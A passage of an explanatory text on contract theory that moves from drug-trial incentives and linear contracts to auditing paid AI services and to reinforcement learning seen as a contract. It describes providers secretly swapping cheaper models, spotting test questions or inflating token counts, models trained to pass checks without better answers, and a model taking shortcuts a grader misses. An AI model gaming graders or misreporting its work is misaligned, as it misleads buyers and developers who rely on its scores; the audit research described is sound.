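Payments along the way are harder to arrange because the regulator cannot take them back if later results are poor. Suppose she pays rⱼ the first time the evidence reaches level aⱼ. A useless drug has a probability of at most 1/aⱼ of ever reaching that level, so the contract is safe if

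Σⱼ rⱼ/aⱼ ≤ C.

If entry costs 10 million dollars and the milestones are 2, 4 and 8, she could pay 16, 4 and 8 million dollars for reaching them, or 2, 4 and 64 million. Both schedules use the whole budget, but the second saves most of it for strong evidence, which a useful drug is much more likely to produce than a useless one.

In this model the company pays once, at the start, and further data cost it nothing. The 2022 paper had already described a version in which companies pay for each stage, but the maximum number of stages must be fixed in advance. In one of that paper's simulations, a company that could stop after any of five stages reached its profit cap almost as often as one that paid for a single large trial, and it usually needed fewer than five stages.

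### Repeated, subsidised and falsified trials

Companies may also run trials that they never report. If approval is worth $1 billion, each trial costs $10 million and a useless drug passes 1 per cent of the time, then each trial breaks even on average. Hiding the failed trials does not make the strategy profitable, because the company still pays for them. But a company willing to break even could run 100 trials and have a 63 per cent chance of approval, so the C/R rule limits the profits from useless drugs but not the number approved.

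Cheap extra attempts are more dangerous. Suppose the company measures five independent outcomes in one trial and reports only the best. A useless drug then passes 4.9 per cent of the time, and the company gains 39 million dollars on average. More generally, Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus find in *A model of multiple hypothesis testing* that regulators should correct for the number of hypotheses to the extent that testing more of them does not raise the cost of research. If costs rise in proportion to the number of hypotheses, no correction is needed.

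In *Incentive-Compatible Critical Values*, Michaillat and McCloskey propose stricter thresholds that account for researchers' efforts to obtain significant results. A regulator setting these thresholds needs some idea of what those efforts cost. Public records of trials would help but are often posted late. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, examined 6,763 studies linked to drugs approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that the average time to post results exceeded the legal limit of one year.

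The cost C must also be money that the company stands to lose. If a public grant covers half of a 10 million dollar trial, the company spends only 5 million. With a 1 per cent false-positive rate and a 1 billion dollar prize, it would receive 10 million on average from testing an ineffective drug. The regulator would have to lower the false-positive rate to 0.5 per cent to remove the expected profit. The same problem arises if a start-up's founders test a doubtful drug with investors' money and lose little when it fails.

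E-values don't protect against false data. In the example, a company that fabricated a successful trial would gain $990 million, so its expected loss from getting caught would have to be at least that large to deter it. Because falsifying data is a hidden action, the regulator must inspect trials and impose penalties.

Statistical tests are useful against hidden actions too. Jeong, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Hazard in LTI Dynamics*, study an agent who controls a system, such as a power grid, with either high or low effort. The principal sees only noisy measurements of the system's behavior. She pays one of two amounts at a set time, and the best rule is to pay the higher amount when the likelihood ratio of high to low effort exceeds a cut-off.

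Unlike the drug company, this agent affects the data through its effort. Let α and β be the probabilities of the higher payment under low and high effort, and let d be the extra cost of high effort. For a risk-neutral agent, ignoring any delay in payment, the formulas of Jeong and colleagues reduce to

low payment = −αd/(β − α) and high payment = (1 − α)d/(β − α).

For the roofer in the first section, α = 0.2, β = 0.8 and d = $200. The homeowner fines him $67 after a leak and pays him $267 after a dry winter, which leaves him no rent. If she cannot fine him, she pays the $333 bonus found earlier.

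## Simple contracts and contracts learned from data

Few people work under contracts like the ones a linear program produces. Commissions for salespeople, crop shares for sharecroppers and royalties for authors are all linear contracts with no fixed wage. Dütting and colleagues know of only one other form that economists commonly report, the debt contract, which resembles a linear one but pays nothing for the poorest results. Holmström and Milgrom's defence of linear pay relied on an agent with exponential utility who makes many small choices. Later defences are based on how much a principal can lose by using a simple contract, or on what such a contract guarantees a principal who knows very little.

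### The best fixed share

In the three-action example, an agent who keeps a share α of the reward earns an average, after the cost of effort, of 0 from no effort, 4α − 1 from moderate effort and 6α − 2 from high effort. Plotted against α, these payoffs are three straight lines, and the agent picks the action whose line is highest at his share. More productive actions have steeper lines, so raising α can only move him towards actions with a larger reward, a higher cost and more total value.

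The principal keeps 1 − α of the reward. Her profit jumps each time the agent switches to a better action and falls steadily in between:

| Agent's share | His choice | Principal's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | No effort | 0 |
| 0.25 | Moderate effort | 3 |
| 0.49 | Moderate effort | 2.04 |
| 0.50 | High effort | 3 |
| 0.75 | High effort | 1.5 |

The principal therefore needs to compare only the shares at which the agent switches actions. Both give her 3, while the best contract of any kind gives her 3.5. A share of one half costs her more than the best contract because it also pays the agent for the middle outcome.

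### How much a fixed share can lose

Dütting and colleagues prove that with n actions, the best contract never earns the principal more than n times as much as the best linear one. Their proof uses the switching points, where the agent is indifferent between two actions. At each point the principal receives all the extra value that the better action creates, so her profit is at least as large as that increase. The increases, including the value of the free action, add up to the most value that any action creates, and no contract can earn her more than that total. There are at most n increases, so the largest is at least 1/n of the total. In the example, the increases are 3 and 1.

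They also bound the loss in terms of how widely the actions differ. If average rewards range from 1 to H, the ratio grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of H, and the same is true for the range of costs. For instance, if every average reward lies between 1 and 16, the ratio is at most 8 however many actions there are. But the ratio can be arbitrarily large even with only three outcomes.

Linear pay does badly when costs use up nearly all of the reward. Suppose each of four actions leads to a certain result:

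| Reward | Cost | Value created | Share needed to induce it | Principal's profit at that share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 8.1 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 100 | 97.2 | 2.8 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 996.3 | 3.7 | 0.999 | 1 |

The principal could pay 996.3 for a result of 1,000 and nothing for any other result, and keep 3.7. With a linear contract, which pays the agent a fixed share of every result, she can earn at most 1. The last action adds 900 to the reward and 899.1 to the cost, so the agent takes it only if his share is at least 99.9 per cent, and he then gets that share of the whole 1,000. With even wider gaps between the actions, the ratio of the two profits approaches 4. Dütting and colleagues argue that few standard models combine many actions with such wide ranges of both reward and cost.

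The principal may also be unsure which type of agent she faces. *Approximate Optimality of Linear Contracts Under Uncertainty* (2022) finds that linear contracts are nearly optimal when this uncertainty is great enough, but in bad cases they fall further short of the optimum as the number of types grows.

### When the agent may have other options

A principal may accept such a loss if she does not know everything the agent can do. Suppose the agent keeps a third of the output, and she knows of one action that would earn him $400 on average after his costs. Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, points out that she can then count on at least $800 on average. The agent may know of another action, but he will choose it only if it also earns him at least $400 on average after his costs, and she keeps two dollars for every dollar she pays him.

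If the known action has average reward R and cost c, a share α guarantees her

((1 − α)/α) × (αR − c).

The best share is √(c/R), which guarantees the principal (√R − √c)². For high effort in the three-action example, the share is about 0.58 and the guarantee is 1.07. In the worst case, the agent has a free shortcut that produces 2.54 on average. The shortcut earns the agent 1.46, the same as high effort, and leaves the principal with 1.07.

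Carroll proves that no other single contract guarantees more. His argument starts with any contract, such as the bonus of 3 for the best outcome. High effort earns the agent 0.5 under this contract, so he will never choose an action that earns him less. Plotting each outcome's reward on the horizontal axis and its payment on the vertical axis gives the points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (7, 3). The average reward and average payment from any action, known or unknown, lie in the triangle between them. Among the points with a payment of at least 0.5, the worst for the principal is on the triangle's upper left edge. It represents a free action that produces 7 with probability 1/6 and otherwise nothing, which leaves her with 4 × 1/6, or 0.67.

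That edge is part of a straight line, and no payment in the contract lies above the line. The principal can use this line as her contract by giving the agent 3/7 of the reward. This still pays 3 for the best outcome but now pays 0.43 for the middle one. Since no payment has fallen, the agent's known actions earn him at least as much as before. Here moderate effort earns him 0.71, so he will reject any shortcut that earns him less. The principal now keeps 4/3 for each unit he receives, so her guarantee rises to 0.95. Raising the agent's share to 0.58 increases the guarantee to 1.07.

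The same construction matches or improves the guarantee of every contract the principal would consider. If the line starts above zero, it includes a fixed wage, which she can drop to save money without changing the agent's choice. *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts* (Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues, 2025) gives a shorter proof, in which finding the worst action is a linear program whose dual supplies the line.

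### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

The guarantee of 1.07 is less than a third of what the principal could earn if she knew that the agent had only three actions. Carroll's principal knows some of the agent's options exactly and has no view about how likely any others are. She must therefore allow for the free shortcut that would harm her most under her contract, however implausible. If no shortcut exists, her cautious share of 0.58 earns her 2.54.

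Linear pay can lose its advantage when the principal can rule out some possibilities. *Robust Performance Evaluation of Independent and Identical Agents* (2024) considers a principal who knows that her agents work independently and have the same unknown options. If she must treat them alike, the contract that gives her the best worst-case payoff is not linear, and each agent's pay depends on the others' results. With two agents who either succeed or fail, each earns more when the other succeeds.

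A principal who can experiment may still do best with linear pay. *Robust Contracts with Exploration* (2022) extends Carroll's model to several periods and describes a case in which, under the worst possible set of actions, nothing she learns is useful. She then does best to offer Carroll's linear contract every time, so repetition does not necessarily make the model less pessimistic.

Kambhampati and colleagues show that she can do better by offering a linear contract with a randomly chosen share. The agent sees the share before he acts, but his options cannot depend on her draw. In the three-action example, suppose she offers 0.5 with probability 0.7 and 0.65 with probability 0.3. At the lower share, the most harmful shortcut is a free one that produces 2, but at the higher share the agent prefers high effort to it. A shortcut that produces 2.92 tempts him at either share, but it leaves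 her with 1.46 at the lower one. The random offer guarantees her about 1.33 on average, and in other cases the gain from randomizing can be arbitrarily large.

A second result from Dütting and colleagues also supports linear pay under milder uncertainty, where the principal knows each action's cost and average reward but not the full probabilities of its outcomes. A linear contract earns her the same whatever those probabilities are, and no other contract has a better worst case. In the example, a linear contract can guarantee her 3. If she instead pays 3 for the best outcome, and every action turns out to produce either 7 or nothing, the agent chooses moderate effort and she keeps only 2.29. *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* (2026) also studies uncertainty about what effort produces rather than about which actions the agent can take.

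### A bonus with a low bar

Linear pay looks much worse when the principal knows the agent's options and has plenty of data about what he did. Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2023), in *Monitoring with Rich Data*, study a risk-averse agent who acts once and generates many independent signals, such as an instructor whose students all write reviews. With enough signals the principal comes close to the first best, and they ask how quickly her remaining loss shrinks as signals are added. A contract with two pay levels, one for passing a test on the data and one for failing, shrinks the loss exponentially, at the fastest rate any contract can achieve. Under linear pay the loss shrinks more slowly.

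To achieve this, the principal must set a low threshold for passing. A careful worker who fails through bad luck loses money, and the principal has to compensate him in advance for that risk. The chance that a careless worker passes is less of a problem, because she can restore the incentive by widening the gap between the two wages.

Suppose careful work costs a worker 200 dollars. A quality-control system takes repeated readings of the finished part, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.5 after careful work or 0 after careless work. With the earlier formula for risk and r = 0.001, the cost of the risk he bears is:

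| Contract | 16 readings | 36 readings | 100 readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay proportional to the average reading | $5.00 | $2.22 | $0.80 |
| Bonus if the average exceeds 0.25 | $5.73 | $1.66 | $0.13 |
| Bonus if the average exceeds 0 | $1.95 | $0.11 | Less than $0.01 |

Half of careless workers would pass the lowest bar, so the bonus has to be about 400 dollars. But a careful worker fails it only about once in 740 times with 36 readings, and once in 3.5 million times with 100.

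The best possible rate depends on how easily the data distinguish the intended action from the easier action that most resembles it. Frick and colleagues measure this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. A principal can therefore rank monitoring systems without knowing how hard the agent finds each action or how much he dislikes risk, provided each system gives her enough data. They also cite a survey in which firms with bonus schemes most often said they paid the bonus to at least three quarters of their workers, which is consistent with a low threshold for earning it.

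They acknowledge that a rate gives no information about any particular amount of data, and that by the time the rate matters, every contract may be close to the first best. In the table, the choice of contract makes a difference of less than a dollar once there are 100 readings. But their own example suggests that the advantage can be substantial with moderate amounts of data.

The two results suit principals who know different things. Frick and colleagues assume the principal can list every way to shirk and knows what readings each would produce. If the agent discovers a trick that gets careless work just past the bonus threshold, she pays the full bonus for it. A fixed share of output limits this damage, because he cannot earn more unless she does too. But Carroll's guarantee holds only if she pays a share of what she values. If she pays a share of test scores or recorded sales instead,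 the agent may be able to raise the measure without benefiting her.

### Learning by trial

A principal who deals with many agents can also experiment. In *The Sample Complexity of Online Contract Design*, Zhu, Bates and colleagues (2022) suppose that she posts a contract in each of S rounds. Each time, a new agent does whatever suits him best, and she sees only the outcome. Her regret is the total profit she loses compared with using the best single contract throughout. Rewards, costs and payments lie between 0 and 1.

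If the principal uses linear contracts, her regret over S rounds can be as low as order S^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. If she may set a separate payment for each of m outcomes, no method can guarantee regret below order S^(1 − 1/(m + 2)), which is almost S when m is large. Leaving out constants, she loses about 10,000 over a million rounds with linear contracts, or 0.01 a round, and about 316,000 with general contracts and ten outcomes. To bring the average loss down to 0.1 a round, she would need about a thousand rounds with linear contracts and a trillion with general ones.

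For linear contracts, the principal tries only shares spaced ε apart. The first of these above the best possible share earns her at most ε less per round, or Sε less over S rounds. She has about 1/ε shares to compare, and standard methods lose roughly √(S/ε) while finding the best of them. The two losses are equal when ε = S^(−1/3), and each is then S^(2/3). Over a million rounds, she would compare about 100 shares.

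This works because a higher share never makes the agent choose a less productive action, so a share that is slightly too high costs the principal little. In the three-action example, raising the share from 0.5 to 0.53 costs her 0.18, while lowering it to 0.47 costs her 0.88 because the agent switches to moderate effort.

Raising a single payment slightly can sharply reduce the principal's profit. The best general contract pays 3 for the best outcome. Adding a payment of 0.1 for the middle outcome makes the agent switch to moderate effort, and the principal's profit drops from 3.5 to 2.45. She can, however, move every payment a little way towards her own reward for that outcome without losing much profit, as in the contracts designed for agents who choose imperfectly. The same is true of nearby directions, so around each contract there is a narrow cone of others that are nearly as good. Zhu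 and colleagues cover the space of contracts with such cones, but the number they need grows exponentially with the number of outcomes.

To show that the difficulty is real, they divide the space into small cubes and construct an agent who takes a different action in each cube. One of these actions takes less effort than it appears to, and the principal can find it only by searching. The two regret figures are also measured against different benchmarks, so a principal who quickly learns the best linear contract may still earn much less than she would with the best general contract.

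The hard cases require an agent with exponentially many actions, so the problem may be easier in practice. Zuo (2024), in *New Perspectives in Online Contract Design*, assumes that identical agents choose a single level of effort with diminishing returns. The principal can then estimate their costs and what their effort produces by trying only linear contracts, and use these estimates to calculate a nearly optimal contract that need not be linear. The number of trials grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

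Zuo also considers a principal who faces the same agent every time. The agent may deliberately work badly under low-paying contracts so that the principal raises his pay. Zuo designs a scheme for linear contracts that limits the resulting regret to order √S.

### Learning from a sample of agents

The principal may have better information than a list of outcomes. In *The Pseudo-Dimension of Contracts*, Dütting, Feldman and colleagues (2024) assume that she has a sample of past agents and knows each one's costs and what each of his actions would produce. She wants a contract whose average profit across the whole population is within ε of the best. She needs a sample of about 1/ε² agents for linear contracts and about m/ε² for contracts with payments between 0 and 1, where m is the number of outcomes. With ten outcomes and ε = 0.05, that is about 400 agents for linear contracts and 4,000 for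 contracts with payments between 0 and 1, leaving out constants and logarithms.

The pseudo-dimension in the title measures how flexible a class of contracts is. A very flexible class is more likely to contain a contract that suits the sampled agents by chance and does badly with everyone else. If payments have no upper limit, no finite sample is enough, because an agent too rare to appear in the sample could collect a payment that wipes out the profit from all the others.

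These numbers are tiny compared with the trillion rounds above. Learning which agents are in the population takes little data if each one's options are known. Trial and error takes so many rounds mainly because the principal has to infer, from outcomes alone, what an agent's actions do.

### An agent who sees the world differently

All of these methods assume that the agent understands the consequences of his own actions. Suppose the homeowner knows that careful work keeps the roof dry with probability 0.8, but the roofer thinks the probability is 0.9. A bonus of 286 dollars is then enough, instead of 333. He expects to clear an average of 57 dollars after his costs but actually clears 29. If he thinks the probability is only 0.4, he demands a bonus of 1,000 dollars, which leaves her nothing.

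*Contracting with an Agent Under Model Mismatch* (Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues, 2026) extends this to tasks with several steps. At each step the principal solves a linear program like the one for hidden action. She calculates her expected payment with the true probabilities, but the incentive constraint uses the agent's beliefs about them. She therefore has reason to promise the most for results he thinks are more likely than they are. In simulations of a small random task, she promised more in total than she would have promised an agent with accurate beliefs, but she paid less on average and earned more. The agent received less than he expected.

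The principal may not know what the agent believes. In further simulations, Yılmaz and colleagues gave her 300 candidate models of his beliefs and 200 episodes in which to learn. She drew a candidate at random, offered the contract that would suit it, watched what the agent did and updated the probability of each candidate. When the agent's true model was among the candidates and each episode had three steps, she consistently identified it. With one step per episode, she sometimes did not, because some situations rarely arose. When the true model was missing, she continued to consider several candidates and her contracts kept changing. Even small errors about his beliefs could noticeably change the payments and her losses.

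The principal in these simulations knows the agent's costs and sees his actions, so her task is much easier than in a hidden-action problem. Yılmaz and colleagues have no theoretical guarantee for the method yet, and they leave unobserved actions to future work.

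## Paying for AI services whose quality is hard to see

A hospital that hires an AI company to summarise medical notes usually pays by the token, a word or word fragment that the language model reads or writes. The hospital can't see which model wrote a summary or how much computation it used. Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen (2024), in *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts*, use this example to show how payment per token creates a hidden-action problem. Like the roofer on a flat fee, the company earns most by cutting its costs, which it can do by running a cheaper model. It can then blame chance if a summary is poor.

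A provider can also let the model write more than the task needs, or report more tokens than the model produced.

### Which model answered?

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, audited 31 commercial endpoints in the summer of 2024. An endpoint is one provider's service for one model, and these all offered versions of Llama, which Meta lets anyone download. The researchers ran Meta's files themselves and tested whether each endpoint's answers came from the same distribution as theirs. Eleven endpoints failed the test, and each audit cost less than a dollar. A provider whose endpoint failed may have used another model, but it may also have stored the model's numbers less precisely to save memory (quantisation) or implemented a setting wrongly.

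The problem looks worse among unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found 17 such services in the code of 187 academic papers and tested 24 endpoints from three of the services. It compared each endpoint's answers to chosen questions with the typical answers of known models. Eleven of the 24 resembled a different model from the one advertised. Two resellers' versions of GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model. In tests on endpoints whose models were known, the method wrongly flagged honest ones 3 per cent of the time, which would produce fewer than one false alarm in 24 on average. But some of the eleven resembled a newer or more expensive model than advertised, so cost-cutting can't explain every mismatch. The study used the official services as its benchmark, so it provides no evidence about them.

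Scoring the answers can reveal problems that an identity test misses. The resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash resembled the real model but answered only about 37 per cent of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84 per cent for the official service. The choice of questions also matters. Qwen2.5-7B, which one reseller appeared to supply in place of GPT-4o-mini, scored 43 per cent on a science test, close to the real model's 45, but only 3 per cent on competition mathematics, where the real model scored 14.

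Careful cheating is harder to detect. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to distinguish a model's text from that of its quantised version, but the classifiers did no better than chance. A provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the advertised model, much as Volkswagen's software detected emissions tests. Or it could substitute a cheaper model for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026) reports that, with 200 requests, tests that allow for the same range of legitimate settings as its own method have no power to detect a provider that replaces 10 per cent of answers.

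Many honest providers add their own standing instructions to a model, and *AgentProv* (2026) reports that this can cause text-based tests to wrongly indicate that the provider substituted another model. Cai and colleagues suggest secure hardware that certifies which model ran. This would make the hidden action visible, but the provider has to agree to install the hardware.

### How many tokens did it use?

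The same text can be split into different numbers of tokens. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that writes "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". A provider that charges by the token could report four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and charge twice as much for the same word. Making providers disclose the probability of each token would not remove the temptation, because they could use a method from the paper that takes little computation to search for longer splits that still look plausible.

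One proposal is to charge by the character. Suppose the price of a text is the sum of the prices of its tokens. If a token costs less than its characters would separately, the provider gains by reporting it as single characters, and if it costs more, the provider gains by reporting the characters as one token. The provider has no incentive to do either only when each token costs the same as its characters would separately. Charging by the character therefore protects the buyer from false token counts, but the provider can still use a cheaper model or produce longer text.

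An auditor who knows the model's token probabilities can also test the reported token counts. Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, estimate how many tokens the model would use on average for each text and subtract that from the reported number. The auditor in effect bets that the provider is cheating, starting with one dollar and multiplying the stake by 1 + λ × (the difference) after each answer, where λ sets the size of the bet. If the provider is honest, the stake has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching 20 dollars, for the same reason as in trials that can stop early. In experiments, the method caught false counts within about 70 answers. Both papers simulated the cheating on open models, so they show that overcharging is possible but not whether any company does it.

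Reasoning models make the bill even harder to check. They write out intermediate steps before answering, and *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) notes that most major providers charge for these steps but show the user only a summary. Brokers that pass requests between companies can also bill for the same call twice. In *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (2026), Du, Feng and colleagues have each provider sign a receipt for every call, so that an auditor can match receipts to charges. This added 54 to 66 milliseconds per request. Buyers still can't tell from a correct count whether the answer is good.

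### Paying for passed checks

The buyer can instead pay for results. Suppose a strong model costs the provider 3 to run on a batch of questions, and its answer to any one question passes a check 80 per cent of the time. A cheap model costs 1 and passes 50 per cent of the time. The buyer checks one answer and pays b if it passes. The provider will use the strong model if

0.8b − 3 ≥ 0.5b − 1,

so b must be at least 6.67. The buyer then pays 5.33 on average for work that costs 3, and the provider keeps an information rent of 2.33.

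She can reduce this rent by checking more answers and paying only if all of them pass:

| Answers checked | Strong model passes all | Cheap model passes all | Payment if all pass | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 50% | 6.67 | 5.33 |
| 2 | 64% | 25% | 5.13 | 3.28 |
| 3 | 51.2% | 12.5% | 5.86 | 3.00 |

With three checks, a payment of 5.17 would be enough to make the strong model the better choice for the provider. But the average payment would then be only 2.65, which is less than the provider's cost, so the payment must rise to 5.86 to satisfy the participation constraint. At that level, the buyer pays no more on average than if she could see which model ran.

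These figures leave out the cost of checking. The second check saves the buyer 2.05 and the third saves 0.28, so she should stop at two if each check costs 0.5. The example also assumes that the results are independent. If failing one check meant failing them all, for both the strong model and the cheap one, further checks would not help.

### The first contracts based on scores

In *Delegated Classification*, Saig, Talgam-Cohen and Rosenfeld studied a related purchase, in which a hospital hires a company to train a classifier, a program that sorts patients into those who need a bed and those who can go home. The company can save money by labelling fewer training examples, so the hospital withholds some labelled cases from the company and pays according to how many the classifier gets right.

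The hospital has a fixed budget, so it looks for the contract with the smallest maximum payment. If the company chooses between two amounts of training, the best contract pays the whole budget for scores that are more likely after the larger amount, and nothing for other scores. The hospital needs a budget equal to the difference in training costs divided by the total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities of the same set of scores under the two amounts of training.

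This aim changes the contract in the example with three checks. The strong model passes at least two checks 89.6 per cent of the time and the cheap model 50 per cent, a difference of 0.396 in probability. A payment of 2/0.396 = 5.05 for two or more passes is therefore enough. The maximum payment falls from 5.86 to 5.05, but the average rises from 3.00 to 4.53.

To set the threshold, the hospital has to predict how accuracy improves with more training data. In experiments with images of handwritten digits, the researchers estimated this from small samples. A forecast that was slightly too low did little harm, but one that was even slightly too high led to a threshold the company couldn't reach, so the company did best by using the smallest data set available.

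Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen extended this approach to text in 2024. An automatic grader scores each answer, for example by running tests on computer code or by having another language model rate it from 1 to 10. The buyer knows how often each of the provider's models earns each score. She doesn't know what the models cost to run, only that the best one costs at most b more than any alternative.

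The safe contract treats every alternative as if it saved the provider the full b. Let TP be the probability that the best model earns the payment, and FP the highest probability that any other model does. The best payment rule makes FP/TP as small as possible, and the average payment has the same form as with two actions:

b/(1 − FP/TP).

If the buyer in the single-check example knew only that the cost difference was at most 2.3, she would have to pay 6.13 on average instead of 5.33.

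The researchers calculated contracts for three sizes of Llama 2, with the largest as the target. Not knowing the costs raised the average payment by 15 per cent, from $4.19 to $4.82 per million tokens. These figures are rough and based on electricity prices. The increase was also about 15 per cent on two sets of programming problems. The contract for the easier set cost more because the smaller models came closer to matching the largest on it.

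The contract with the lowest average payment pays only for the highest marks, up to 12.20 dollars. A contract designed to keep the largest payment low pays nothing for poor answers, a standard amount for most and extra for the best. It pays at most 6.63 dollars and an average of 5.48 dollars.

### Deciding when to look more closely

A careful evaluation may cost more than it saves, so the buyer may want to use it selectively. Suppose each check in the example costs her 0.5. Checking two answers in every batch brings her total cost to 4.28. If the first answer fails, the provider earns nothing for the batch anyway, so the buyer can skip the second check. She then makes 1.8 checks on average, which lowers her total cost to 4.18 without changing the provider's incentives.

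*Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) generalises this idea. The buyer first sees a free, coarse score. The contract specifies in advance which scores trigger a costly inspection, what she pays after each inspection result, and what she pays if she doesn't inspect. Once she has chosen which scores trigger an inspection, she can find the cheapest payments with a linear program. But the number of possible inspection plans doubles with each additional score. Fast methods exist when the provider has only a few models, or when the two evaluations are independent, but in general it is computationally hard even to approximate the cheapest contract roughly.

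The buyer could inspect a random tenth of the batches and pay ten times as much for each pass. She would spend a tenth as much on checking, and a risk-neutral provider would have the same incentives. But she could always save more by checking less often and promising a larger payment, so there is no best contract, and the promises soon become too large to believe. The researchers restore a best contract by assuming either that inspection can only lower the payment or that the buyer cannot commit to inspecting with a given probability.

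The researchers tested contracts without random inspection on two sets of data. In the first, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o Mini and GPT-4o answered 805 general questions. The coarse score was whether an answer exceeded 250 characters, and the inspection was a human judgement of whether it beat a reference answer. The researchers assumed that each answer that beat the reference was worth 2 dollars to the buyer. The best contract inspects only short answers. It pays 47 cents for a short answer that beats the reference and 3 cents for any long answer. Under this contract, the provider does best by using GPT-4o, and the buyer gains 1 dollar per answer on average, 14 per cent more than under the best contract without selective inspection. But the analysis assumes that the provider cannot tell GPT-4o to write longer or shorter answers. A real provider could, and might learn to raise its pay that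 way.

The second set came from software repairs by six OpenAI models, with GPT-5 as the target. The buyer ran two tests and then decided whether to run eight more. When testing was cheap, the best contract called for the extra tests if both initial tests passed. At higher costs it called for them only if both failed, and at still higher costs it called for none.

Selective inspection doesn't always benefit both sides. In one of the paper's examples, the better model creates a net value of 1, but the buyer can identify its work only through an inspection that also costs 1, so she gains nothing.

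Whether the provider gains from the contract with a selective second check depends on its earlier profit. Suppose the buyer in the repeated-check example expects the cheap model and pays 1 for it. The contract raises the provider's profit from zero to 0.28 and the buyer's total cost by 3.18. Both gain if the strong model's work is worth over 3.18 more to her than the cheap model's. But if she has been paying 3 for the strong model and unknowingly receiving the cheap one, the contract would cut the provider's profit from 2 to 0.28.

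### Choosing a model and a token budget

Many providers choose how long a model works as well as which model to run. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, study a linear contract for such an agent. They assume that after x tokens a model's accuracy is

M(1 − e^(−kx)),

where M is the highest accuracy it can reach and k measures how quickly it gets there. If the agent keeps a share α of the value and each token costs c, he chooses

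x = (1/k) ln(αMk/c)

tokens, or none if αMk is less than c. A larger share therefore makes him use more tokens with a given model. At some point it may also make him switch to a better model. Some models also use a fixed number of tokens before they produce any correct answers, which adds to the agent's costs but does not change the best number of tokens after that point.

In one case, Sreenivas and Larson compare two small Llama models on mathematics problems, with the larger costing four times as much per token. The agent switches to the larger model when his share of the value reaches 37 per cent. By their estimates, accuracy then jumps from about 47 to 70 per cent, while the number of tokens falls from about 690 to 590, so token use is a poor guide to quality here. If the buyer could specify the larger model in the contract, she would do best to give the agent only 23 per cent, and she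 would keep about 10 per cent more value. In another pairing, the agent would not choose the more capable model even if he received all the value, because its extra accuracy was not worth its cost.

Sreenivas and Larson also let a learning algorithm play the agent, choosing models and token budgets by trial and error. It usually switched models at a share within 10 to 15 per cent of the predicted share. The researchers set most of the prices to produce a switch, and they could check answers against a key at no cost. The experiment therefore supports their calculations but doesn't show how commercial providers would respond.

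### Who sets the price and who marks the work

Velasco and colleagues point out that in the market for AI services the provider, not the principal, sets the price rule, and most buyers have little say. A large health-care company might be able to negotiate payment by result instead of the usual token price or subscription. A provider might also offer payment by result to win customers, because under the three-check contract a provider with the strong model breaks even, while one with only the cheap model would lose 0.27 per batch.

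Payment by result also gives providers a reason to train models to pass the checks. If the cheap model learned to pass 75 per cent of the time without giving better answers, the average payment under the single-check contract would have to rise from 5.33 to 32. At 80 per cent, no payment for passing would make the provider choose the strong model. Using several kinds of check may help. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) simulated a scheme that combined checking with control over an agent's resources and future work, and the rate of gaming fell from 33 to 12 per cent. However, the simulation specified in advance how agents respond to incentives, so real systems may game the scheme in ways it leaves out.

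The buyer may cheat too. If she grades the answers herself, she can save money by failing good ones, so the provider will want a grader that both sides can verify. She also knows more than the provider about the questions she plans to send. The cost of generating text rises roughly with its length, and a price per token accounts for this. A provider that charged a fixed amount per correct answer would attract buyers with unusually long or difficult questions, just as an insurer that charges everyone the same premium attracts owners of weak roofs.

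## AI systems as agents

A company that sells an AI service knows more about the work than its customers do, but it can't watch everything its own model does. Developers train many models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, an automatic grader scores the result, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make high-scoring behaviour more common. The rule that assigns the scores is the reward function.

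Most of the terms of contract theory have a counterpart in this process:

| Contract theory | Training an AI system |
|---|---|
| Principal | Developer |
| Agent | Model |
| Contract | Reward function |
| Observable outcome | Graded output |
| Hidden action | How the model got its result, for example by a shortcut that the grader misses |
| Type | Dispositions the model already has |
| Outside option | None |

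### Where the comparison fails

An employer pays for what a worker does and usually takes his preferences as given. Training changes the agent. Suppose a model does a task carefully with probability p and otherwise takes a shortcut. Careful work scores R₁ on average and the shortcut scores R₂. Let θ be the logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p), which the algorithm can adjust. After each attempt, the simplest training rule moves θ in proportion to the score times the rate at which the log-probability of what the model did changes with θ. That rate is 1 − p for careful work and −p for the shortcut, so the average change in θ is proportional to

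p(1 − p)R₁ − (1 − p)pR₂ = p(1 − p)(R₁ − R₂).

Training therefore makes careful work more common whenever it scores higher. This is the incentive compatibility constraint without the cost of effort, which enters only if the developer deducts points for effort, for instance by penalising long answers. The formula also contains the factor p(1 − p), which is absent from the standard principal-agent model. This factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but about 0.001 when p is 0.001, so the AI model learns about 250 times more slowly in the second case. A worker can respond at once to a bonus for something he has never done, but this kind of training can only strengthen behaviour that the AI model sometimes tries.

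Training uses the same kind of rate as fₐ/f in Holmström's condition for the best wage, but uses it to determine how far the algorithm changes the agent rather than how much the principal pays.

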